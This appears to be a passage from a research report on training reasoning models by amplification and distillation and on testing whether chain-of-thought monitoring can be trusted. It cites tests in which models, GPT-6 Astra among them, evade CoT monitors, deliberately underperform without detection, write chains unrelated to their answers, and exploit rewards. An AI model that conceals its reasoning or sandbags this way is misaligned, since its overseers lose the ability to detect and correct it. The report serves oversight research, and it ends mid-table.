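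They suspected that many important applications would learn a reward function from Amplify^H(X) and train X to maximise it with reinforcement learning, much as in the approval-based variant Hubinger describes. A developer can therefore distil with reinforcement learning and still follow the scheme, provided the reward comes from the amplified overseer.

### Three ways to train on better answers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used three methods in making its reasoning model R1 and the smaller models derived from it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the process. DeepSeek began with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which turned a base model into one called R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for the required format. Training then used each attempt's advantage over the rest of its group:

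advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the right format, the correct attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely, including any bad reasoning, and the text of the others less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training.

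This method reinforces whatever the model did when its answer passed the checker. That changes the model's policy, meaning its tendency to write one thing rather than another, without having the model copy the output of a better system.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned the model on selected reasoning traces. The model writes many solutions, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model is trained by supervised learning to imitate the whole trace as well as the answer. The filter determines which solutions count as good. If it lets cheating through, cheating becomes more common among the solutions it keeps, as with best-of-n sampling, and training then teaches the model to cheat even in a single attempt.

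Finally, DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek fine-tuned them on R1's outputs instead of running reinforcement learning on each one. The smaller models learned to approximate R1's policy by copying its traces, so their training signal came from R1 and, indirectly, partly from the checkers used to train R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters, in which the distilled model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME and a model trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47.0. This kind of distillation lets a good model run with less compute, but it doesn't produce a model better than the teacher unless someone then amplifies the smaller one.

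| Method | Where the better output comes from | What the model copies | What sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, 2018 | An overseer with copies of the model | The answer | How the overseer splits and combines questions |
| Expert iteration | Tree search | The choice of move | The result of the game |
| Fine-tuning on selected traces | Repeated sampling | The trace and the answer | The filter |
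| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | The model's more successful attempts | Nothing directly; its own policy changes | The checker |
| Distilling into a smaller model | A larger reasoning model | The teacher's traces, and so roughly its policy | The teacher and whatever trained it |

In mathematics and programming, current training is much closer to expert iteration than to iterated amplification, because it uses an external objective to select which outputs to reinforce. But it also differs from expert iteration. Anthony and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the network both to discover plans and to generalise them, whereas expert iteration uses a search to discover them. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes that search as improving the policy by several steps at once instead of one.

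A reasoning model's long chain of thought can replace some of the search, but the model still has to write the chain after training. By contrast, X in the 2018 scheme and the apprentice in expert iteration learned to produce directly what had previously taken many calls. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improves performance somewhat at a fixed chain length, but that most of the gains come from making longer chains productive. If he is right, this training mainly improves the amplification step and does only a little distillation.

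On tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek's training had a little more in common with iterated amplification. To build a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare each pair of answers four times, averaged the verdicts, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. Combining several judgements is a weak form of amplification, but this process didn't split the question into parts. DeepSeek used this kind of reward in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead the model being trained to exploit the reward model.

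### Deep Cogito's claim and Ord's ladder

The company Deep Cogito says it already trains language models by iterated distillation and amplification. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five such models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built from Llama and Qwen base models. The company describes amplification as using more computation to reach a better solution, with techniques similar to chains of thought, answer verification and sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the improvement into the model's parameters, and the company repeats the two steps.

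Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* describes the main goal as turning "inference time search to intuition". In this respect the method is closer to the original iterated amplification scheme than ordinary training of reasoning models is, because it aims to improve the answer the model gives without a long chain of thought. According to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, the company's chief executive, Drishan Arora, compares the goal to AlphaGo's improvement through self-play.

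The overseer in Deep Cogito's method is harder to identify. The company says it uses the method in all domains, including those without checkable answers, but its v1 announcement doesn't explain who or what decides which answers are better in those domains. "Answer verification" could mean anything from running a test to asking the same model again. The company presents freedom from the overseer's limitations as the main advantage of its method. Christiano and colleagues also wanted X to surpass the person's unaided ability, but in their scheme the person still decided what counted as a good answer.

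Deep Cogito's evidence consists of benchmark scores. Its 70-billion-parameter model beat Llama 3.3 70B, for example, but comparing finished models from different developers doesn't show how much repeating the loop helped. The company calls its method an alignment strategy, but the v1 announcement includes no measurement of alignment.

*SAGE-32B* (2026) uses the name "Distillation and Amplification" even more loosely, for a pipeline in which a model learns from 5 million records of a stronger DeepSeek model using tools. Copying a stronger teacher may work well, but the student isn't learning from an amplified version of itself.

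Ord describes the loop as a possibility in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers would start with a model such as GPT-4o and amplify it with a large amount of hidden reasoning. They would then train a new model to give the amplified model's final answers without the reasoning, and repeat the process with the new model. His proof of concept is AlphaGo Zero, whose final network played at about the level of a human professional even without search.

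He doubts that this will transfer easily to language models. The process might soon reach a plateau, need rapidly growing models to absorb each round, or take too many steps or too many years of engineering. He also leaves open what training signal would replace the result of a game of Go. He says access to the truth is particularly important for that signal in mathematics and programming. For writing, he suggests producing many essays, editing them several times and keeping those that score best on originality, insight and lack of detectable errors. Whoever chose and applied those criteria would be acting as the overseer.

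If the loop did work, Ord thinks it could count as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. A company could take a model through many rounds before releasing it, and outsiders would not know how capable it had become. He thinks the EU AI Act's compute threshold would not solve this, because it requires oversight only once a company deploys the model. He favours requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones.

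### Has reasoning alone proved too weak?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, asked on LessWrong why iterated amplification had not become the main way to make models more capable. He had the impression that language models, even after training on nearly all human writing, reason too poorly to become arbitrarily capable through iteration alone, and that companies therefore turned to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. He wondered whether the weakness was in language models, in human reasoning (in which case HCH would never have worked) or in reasoning itself.

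One respondent blamed a mixture of these, thinking that language models had a fixable deficiency but also that reasoning can't make up for missing evidence, and that getting more evidence from the world often takes much less effort than reasoning something out. A tree of people consulting one another, however large, could not predict distant weather from a limited set of measurements. The respondent also argued that reinforcement learning already contains part of the idea, since a model that takes a long time to solve a problem can learn to solve it faster.

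Another commenter accepted this but pointed out that a model must already tend to try promising approaches before it can find anything worth learning. Checkable examples of mathematics and programming on the internet could instill that tendency up to human level and somewhat beyond, but he expected the approach to have limits. A third suspected that the two kinds of training would change a model in much the same way, because both make successful text more likely, and asked Dai to describe how iterated amplification would work.

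That suspicion is reasonable about the mechanics, but it leaves out how each method decides that a text is successful. In practice, DeepSeek chose pure reinforcement learning because it thought human demonstrations would limit what the model discovered, and it used rule-based rewards because it had seen models exploit learned ones. These reasons favour reinforcement learning wherever a reliable checker exists, but they don't show that iterated amplification would fail elsewhere. DeepSeek says scaling up pure reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward.

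In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested on a small scale whether a model can improve without external answers. The model solves a problem, then solves it again with its previous solution in view, as often as the budget allows, without being told whether that solution was right. They then train the model to make its first attempt more like what it would write after seeing a solution, and its second more like what it would write after seeing a refined one.

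They describe the refinement with two probabilities. A step corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. If these stay constant, repeated refinement approaches an accuracy of

f / (f + b).

With f = 0.2 and b = 0.05, a model that starts at 60 per cent reaches 65 per cent after one step and approaches 80 per cent after many.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, under idealised training, after n rounds the model's first attempt is as good as the original model's attempt n + 1. Training therefore gets the model to the original model's limit faster, without raising that limit. In this idealised picture, a model that would never correct a certain mistake, however often it rechecked its answer, would not learn to correct it from this training.

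The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics competitions.

| Model | Original, one attempt | Trained, one attempt | Original, refined | Trained, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8% | 42.0% | 39.7% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8% | 61.9% | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1% | 64.2% | 66.3% | 72.2% |

Training improved both the models' first answers and their refined ones, which is what iterated amplification needs. But Wu and colleagues trained each model on the questions they tested it on, without using the correct answers, and measured only accuracy in mathematics. The gains are evidence against the strongest version of Dai's worry, that iteration without outside answers produces no improvement, but they don't show that improvement can continue to arbitrary levels. The loop needs no external objective, but it also has no overseer, because the standard for a better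 answer comes from how the model already tends to revise.

### What reasoning training does to safe behaviour

Kini, Reddy and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these kinds of training in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (June 2026). They tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The baseline was five instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. Of the other ten, three were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, three were trained with reinforcement learning and four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers judged only final answers, so unsafe material in a chain of thought did not count.

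| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on traces | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity, instructions forbidding it | 13.5% | 40.9% | 20.9% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, general jailbreak | 1.8% | 6.9% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
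| Refusal of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Refusal of questions about events after training | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The general jailbreaks here did not name a group to stereotype. Lower figures are better in every row except the last, where a model should admit that it doesn't know.

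Distilled models stayed closest to the instruction-tuned baseline on toxicity and beat it on privacy. In the privacy test, researchers put personal details of five people in the prompt and then asked for one of them. After three examples that encouraged disclosure, the instruction-tuned models leaked the information 96.5 per cent of the time and the distilled models 49.7 per cent. After three examples of refusing, the rates were 22.4 and 5.1 per cent. Models fine-tuned on traces still leaked the information 82.7 per cent of the time after the examples of refusing.

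Distillation did not preserve safe behaviour in general, though. When Kini and colleagues compared instruction-tuned and distilled models on a set of harmful requests, the safety score fell from 80 to 20 per cent, a drop that toxicity and privacy tests alone would not have shown.

These results show that reasoning models can lose safe behaviour that comparable models have, but they are weaker evidence about which training method causes the loss. DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning them on traces, so the distilled and fine-tuned groups differed mainly in their data, not in their basic kind of training. The group labelled fine-tuned contains only one series of models, s1.1. These models also refused 74 per cent of news questions from 2023 and answered almost none correctly, so their problem was probably more general than a loss of alignment. DeepScaleR, one of the three reinforcement-learning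 models, started from a distilled version of R1, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two methods.

Kini and colleagues suggest that the models regressed because training shifted their behaviour as a whole away from the baseline. They measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which researchers also use for best-of-n sampling. On harmless ethics questions, the divergence was 19 for the reinforcement-learning model, 27 for the distilled one and 410 for the one fine-tuned on traces, the same order as their groups' refusal rates. The pattern is less clear for toxicity. With neutral instructions, the distilled model had a slightly higher divergence than the reinforcement-learning model (357 against 346), although distilled models were less toxic on average. A large divergence is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show whether a particular behaviour has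 become worse.

Rewarding correct answers does nothing to preserve safe behaviour that doesn't affect correctness. In iterated amplification, the overseer's judgment is supposed to shape every training answer, including whether to refuse. DeepSeek did add a safety reward in R1's final training stage, based on responses to 106,000 prompts that it labelled safe or unsafe. Developers can therefore train for safety as well as correctness, but they have to decide in advance which behaviours to protect.

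### Measuring alignment at every round

Comparing a model before and after one round of training can't show what happens when the loop repeats. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and superstitious optimism, and trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored how strong the trait was after each round.

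With supervised fine-tuning, the traits usually persisted or faded. In a related setting where models learned from free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs met the researchers' definition of strengthening a trait, which was a rise of at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth round or later. Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the result. One model became steadily more superstitious with 24 initial examples, but with 26 the trait had almost disappeared by the sixth round. When a trait grew under supervised fine-tuning, the model generally also became less coherent, and one ended up writing mostly lucky emojis.

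Training on preferences had a different effect. Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer its latest outputs to the original model's. This could reliably strengthen a trait if each round continued from the previous round's weights, but the effect mostly vanished when they restarted each round from the original model and carried only the data forward.

This suggests that copying outputs alone does not usually make a small flaw grow, but a loop that keeps pushing in one direction can. The result is only partly reassuring, since a trait could also survive 20 rounds of copying. The experiment also left out the amplification step, so the models weren't becoming more capable. A tendency that does little harm in a weak model could do much more harm in a strong one, even if its score never rose.

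Iterated amplification depends on the model staying aligned through every round. In Hubinger's version with intermittent oversight, the overseer inspects the model each time its training target changes. The developers of the training pipelines described here report no comparable check. DeepSeek gives results on about 20 capability benchmarks at five stages of R1's development, but its overall safety verdict, that R1 is about as safe as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, applies to the finished model. Kini and colleagues found no safety results in the technical reports for Qwen3, DeepScaleR and s1. Developers may run checks they don't publish. Roe and colleagues measured unwanted traits after every round, which shows that such monitoring is practical. But they scored models' replies to test prompts, so a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass every round.

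## Checking whether the model needs its written reasoning

Scoring a model's replies can't show whether it behaves well only during tests, so an overseer would also like to read how it reached them. The inspectability test relies on the assumption that the model does its reasoning in the text. But a model that could have answered without writing anything may have chosen its answer before starting its chain of thought, then written a plausible case for it. Before interpreting a chain, an overseer should therefore check its necessity, meaning whether the model could have reached the answer without it.

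### Why long calculations have to pass through text

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token up through a stack of layers. The largest current models probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. A layer can use what lower layers computed for the current and earlier tokens, but it can't send anything back down. To build on the top layer's result, the model has to write a token, which then enters at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through the chain of thought at some point.

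A task that takes a person a page of working may need very little serial work from a model, so it is easy to misjudge how long a task must be before the model needs written reasoning. In the permutation puzzle from the 2018 experiments, a person who follows the table for 64 steps makes 64 lookups in a row. A network could instead combine the table with itself for all 64 items at once, which shows where each item goes after two steps. Combining the result with itself in the same way gives four steps, then eight, and reaches 64 after six rounds in total.

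Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest series of operations a model can carry out between one readable step and the next. They break the model's calculation into simple operations on one or two numbers and count how many have to happen in sequence. Adding 1,024 numbers counts as ten operations, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

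For the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family that they analysed, the depth is at most

4,370 + 8 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 4,490, and doubling the length would add only 8. A chain of 1,000 tokens, by contrast, allows up to about 4.5 million operations in sequence, but with a readable token at least once every 4,490. The largest Gemma 3 model has a limit of 11,662.

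These are upper limits on what the design allows. They don't show how much of a hard problem a particular model can solve within them, and a better-trained model may solve more at the same depth.

### Rationalisation and computation

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguished two roles a chain of thought can play, based on whether the model needs it to do the task. If the model can do the task without a chain, the text may be an after-the-fact rationalisation. When the chain is necessary, some of the computation has to happen in the text, so a reader can learn something from it.

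A model with a bias against certain surnames, for example, could reject a loan application in a single step and then write three paragraphs about the applicant's income that it didn't need to reach the decision. But to move money through 20 accounts while keeping every transfer below a reporting limit, a model has to keep track of balances and will probably have to write them down.

In earlier studies, models had left the real influence on their behaviour out of their chains of thought. Emmons and colleagues adapted those experiments by making the bad behaviour hard enough that a model had to reason to carry it out, and the models then exposed what they were doing. When the researchers pushed models to evade a monitor, the models could learn to do so, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

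OpenAI has tested the same idea on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers chose mathematics problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. They gave Astra a programming task and told it to secretly solve one of these problems too and hide the numerical answer in its code. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions caught it every time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task.

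This supports the argument when the work requires long reasoning. However, the monitor's task was easier than it would be in practice, because it was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics. Monitoring can also fail when the model needs its written reasoning, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) indicates.

### How much a model can do without writing

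Researchers summarise what a model can do without a chain of thought as a time horizon. For each question, they measure or estimate how long a skilled person would take to answer it, then fit a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is half. The result depends on the human times, which are usually estimates for large sets of questions.

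*Think Fast* (June 2026) tests models without a chain of thought on over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. It estimates that GPT-5.5's 50 per cent horizon is above 3 minutes and that the horizon has doubled about once a year. Its median projections are above 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with wide uncertainty.

| Measurement | Model | Horizon without a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 minutes |
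| *Think Fast*, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Above 3 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.6 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 30.9 minutes |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the first of these measurements on easy mathematics problems. In Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, he compared the result with the time horizon of the best models when they could reason in writing, which was probably several hours on harder competition problems. If "several" means four, written reasoning extended the horizon about 70-fold. Greenblatt found that the horizon without written reasoning was doubling every nine months, and he thought the horizon with it was growing faster. This somewhat reassured him, because it meant that models were increasingly dependent on written reasoning.

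Astra does not fit that pattern well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured its horizon without written reasoning as nearly nine times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Unless Astra's horizon with reasoning grew by as much, it depends less on its written reasoning than its predecessor did. If the figures are comparable, Astra has already passed the median projection for 2030. But AISI used competition mathematics, whereas *Think Fast* used a wide range of questions, and AISI warns that its estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

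*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon at 8 minutes to 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a broader set of questions, though it says a reliable figure would need longer tasks. A commenter on the post objects that the range assumes Astra would fail every question that takes people more than two hours, and suspects Astra might get about half of the next batch right. The commenter thinks Astra has no well-defined horizon because its success doesn't fall smoothly as tasks get longer.

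Astra's skill without a chain of thought is uneven. Rohan Subramani tested it on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence, such as the population of the place where a book's author was born. He reports in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without chain of thought* that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a selection of questions that Sol handled badly, Astra did well on some and badly on others.

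A horizon is also a poor guide to where a chain becomes necessary, since a model still succeeds fairly often beyond it. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the human time doubles. A model with a horizon of 3.6 minutes would then answer 9 per cent of questions that take people 36 minutes, and its success rate would not fall to 1 per cent until questions took people about six hours. With a horizon of 30.9 minutes, it would not fall that low until about 51 hours. The real curves may be steeper, but a task just above the 50 per cent horizon doesn't meet Emmons and colleagues' condition.

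### Looped layers and latent reasoning

A change in architecture can also make a model need its chain of thought less. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times for each token. Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and runs all of them four times, so each token passes through 192 layers before the model writes the next one. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens.

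Other designs, such as Coconut, have a latent chain of thought with no text in the loop. The table shows roughly how many layers could run in sequence without a readable step, for a model with 100 layers that processes 5,000 tokens or steps.

| Design | What carries results forward | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens | 100 |
| Looped transformer, two passes | The same block's output, once per token, then written tokens | 200 |
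| Recurrent network | An internal state, from each token to the next | 5,100 |
| Latent chain of thought | Vectors in place of written tokens | 500,000 |

Two passes are therefore a small change compared with a latent chain. In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, calls looping a tiny tweak and disputes that it necessarily obscures the chain of thought.

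For some designs, the opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces a block of text by revising it in up to 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at only 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate versions count as readable. If they don't, the depth is up to about 48 times as great, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

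*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as readable if the model first learned to produce that kind of output from material people can understand, if nobody has since added new kinds of output such as vectors, and if nobody has altered the model to use the old kinds as a code for something else. By this rule, opaque serial depth in open models has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. Developers can calculate it before training starts, so it can help them decide what to build. But the rule deliberately ignores the effects of reinforcement learning, so a chain of thought would still count as readable if that training had made it unintelligible.

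Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether extra loops make a chain less informative. They ran two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, at the usual four loops and at six and eight. Each of the eight tasks added something to the question that could influence the answer. Five added the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and the other three added a condition the model should take into account. A second model judged whether the chain acknowledged this influence.

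The score adjusts for answers the model would have got right without the guess. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time with the guess and 40 per cent without it, at least half of its correct answers with the guess must be due to the guess. If the monitor finds the influence in only a quarter of all its correct answers with the guess, the score is 50 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also told the models to conceal the influence. The table shows the smaller model's scores under this instruction on the three tasks where extra loops made a consistent difference.

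| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores changed little. Changes in the score did not correlate significantly with changes in chain length or accuracy, so neither shorter chains nor worse answers explain the declines. In one logic puzzle, the model with four loops openly worked towards the user's guess. With six loops it treated the guess as a check on its own work, and with eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

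In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues found no sign that looped models are generally harder to monitor. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, scored 81 per cent on average when not instructed to conceal anything, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth scored between 67 and 77 per cent. The models also differ in training data and ability, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one within the Ouro family. Kuhn and colleagues (2026) found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in the setting they studied.

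The Ouro result is suggestive, but it comes from very small models running at twice their default number of loops. It also doesn't directly measure whether the models need their written reasoning. Copying a user's guess takes no reasoning at any depth, so the models could have left the guess out of their chains of thought even at the default four loops. The extra loops may have made them better at following the instruction to conceal it.

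### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. When researchers prevented Astra from writing out its reasoning, it could still do far more tasks than its predecessors. Some of these tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so Astra could not have moved its reasoning into the answer or into tool calls.

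Even when researchers did nothing to encourage concealment, Astra generally wrote shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and left more of them empty or nearly empty. These short and empty chains account for most of the drop in monitorability. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the difference mostly disappeared, although Astra's chains still revealed less on two sets of tasks.

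Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling what its chain contains. When researchers asked the models to follow rules such as avoiding certain words in their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, the researchers asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about something else. It filled its chain with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so the chain clearly played no part in finding the answer.

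The same ability matters when a model is trying to hide something. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on purpose on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their chains of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. Choosing a wrong answer on purpose takes little reasoning, so Astra could do it without writing down its intention.

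In another test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings it wrote none. A monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught every attack.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. It infers that evasion may be largely confined to misbehaviour that doesn't require a chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues make the same argument, and the mathematics experiment supports it, but the protection weakens as Astra becomes able to do more tasks without a chain. OpenAI released the model partly because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions in its behavioural tests. It says it won't accept further loss of monitoring beyond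 a limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported similar difficulties with their own models, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

The cause of the change is uncertain. Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses looped layers, also called recurrent depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication of causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Kahn also reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Davies and Bearman, whose account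 runs to October 2026, write that OpenAI "has not categorically confirmed" the design.

Pachocki has since said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as Sheffield and colleagues note. If so, Astra is far shallower than a model with a latent chain. Extra depth might still have contributed to the longer horizon, since a few more sequential steps could decide whether a model solves a problem in one go. OpenAI is fairly sure that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning and correlates with the ability to work without a chain. A standard transformer could therefore lose much of its need for written reasoning simply by becoming more capable.

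### Running the test

How much a model needs its written reasoning varies widely between tasks, so an overseer has to measure it on the kind of task in question. Emmons and colleagues' argument suggests a simple way to do this.

1. Decide which answer or action the record is supposed to explain.
2. Run a set of similar tasks many times with the chain of thought and measure how often the model succeeds.
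3. Run them again without it, and require an immediate answer so that the model can't reason in its reply or its tool calls.
4. Compare the two success rates, task by task where possible.
5. Treat the chain as evidence of how the model reached the answer only where success without it is near zero.

Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of a set of problems with a chain and 40 per cent without. Up to half of its successes may then be on problems it could have solved without writing anything, and a reader can't tell from the chain which ones they are. If it solves only 2 per cent without a chain, that share falls to about one success in 40. Showing that a rate is near zero takes many attempts. A model that fails 30 times out of 30 could still have a true success rate of almost 10 per cent, while 300 failures out of 300 would lower the plausible maximum to about 1 per cent.

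The choice in the first step matters because a model may need a chain for a task as a whole but not for the part that worries the overseer. For example, a programming agent may need thousands of tokens of reasoning to repair a program but none to decide to leave a security check switched off. For that decision, the overseer should test whether the model can make the harmful change without a chain, rather than whether it can complete the repair without one.

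The third step should also give the model a fair chance. In earlier work, Greenblatt found that repeating the question substantially improved models' answers when they responded without a chain, and that meaningless filler text could help too. Extra tokens allow a transformer to do more parallel computation even if they contain no reasoning. If filler of the same length raises success as much as the chain does, the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than the written reasoning, and the chain reveals little about how the model got the answer.

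A model could also fail the third step on purpose, which would make its chain of thought look necessary when it isn't. This is a realistic concern for strong models because Astra is good at hiding deliberate underperformance, though there is no evidence that it does this without being instructed to. Outside overseers also face a practical obstacle, because OpenAI has no current plans to let users turn Astra's reasoning off.

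In a scaffold, the overseer can apply the same test to the messages between agents by comparing the whole system with a single call that has to answer immediately. If the single call fails where the system succeeds, and the workers have separate contexts, the system must rely on some of the information in the briefs and reports. The reasoning inside each worker needs its own test. Good decomposition makes a worker less likely to need its written reasoning, because smaller subquestions are more likely to fit into a single forward pass (one run through the model's layers).

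By design, distillation also makes a chain of thought less necessary. A developer who repeats the loop would therefore have to rerun the test after every round, because the new model may no longer need the chain.

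## Checking whether the written reasoning names what drove the answer

A model that can't reach an answer without its chain of thought may still omit from that chain something that influenced the answer. A chain is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Nobody can yet read that computation directly, so researchers use an indirect, partial test of faithfulness. They change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the chain mentions what they changed.

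### Adding a hint

The experiment goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For instance, they attributed an answer to an expert or always put the correct answer in the same position in the worked examples. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

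Young's own experiment, which uses multiple-choice questions, shows how the method works today.

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If its answer has changed to the hinted one, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, another model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

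The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers whose chains of thought acknowledge the hint. The hints vary in how respectable their sources are. One attributes the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and a third to someone who gained unauthorised access to the answer key.

The third step can wrongly attribute a chance change in the model's answer to the hint. Suppose a model picks option B, the hinted answer, in 20 per cent of its runs, with or without the hint. In 16 per cent of pairs of runs (0.8 × 0.2), it will pick another option without the hint and B with it, although the hint had no effect. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended, so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

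### Rates from 25 to 90 per cent

Anthropic published the best-known results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't omitting the hint to save space. Outcome-based reinforcement learning raised the rates a little and then stopped helping. When such training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

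Young repeated the hint experiment with 498 questions and 12 open reasoning models, some of them from early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate, and the type of hint mattered more.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Chains that acknowledged it |
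|---|---|---|
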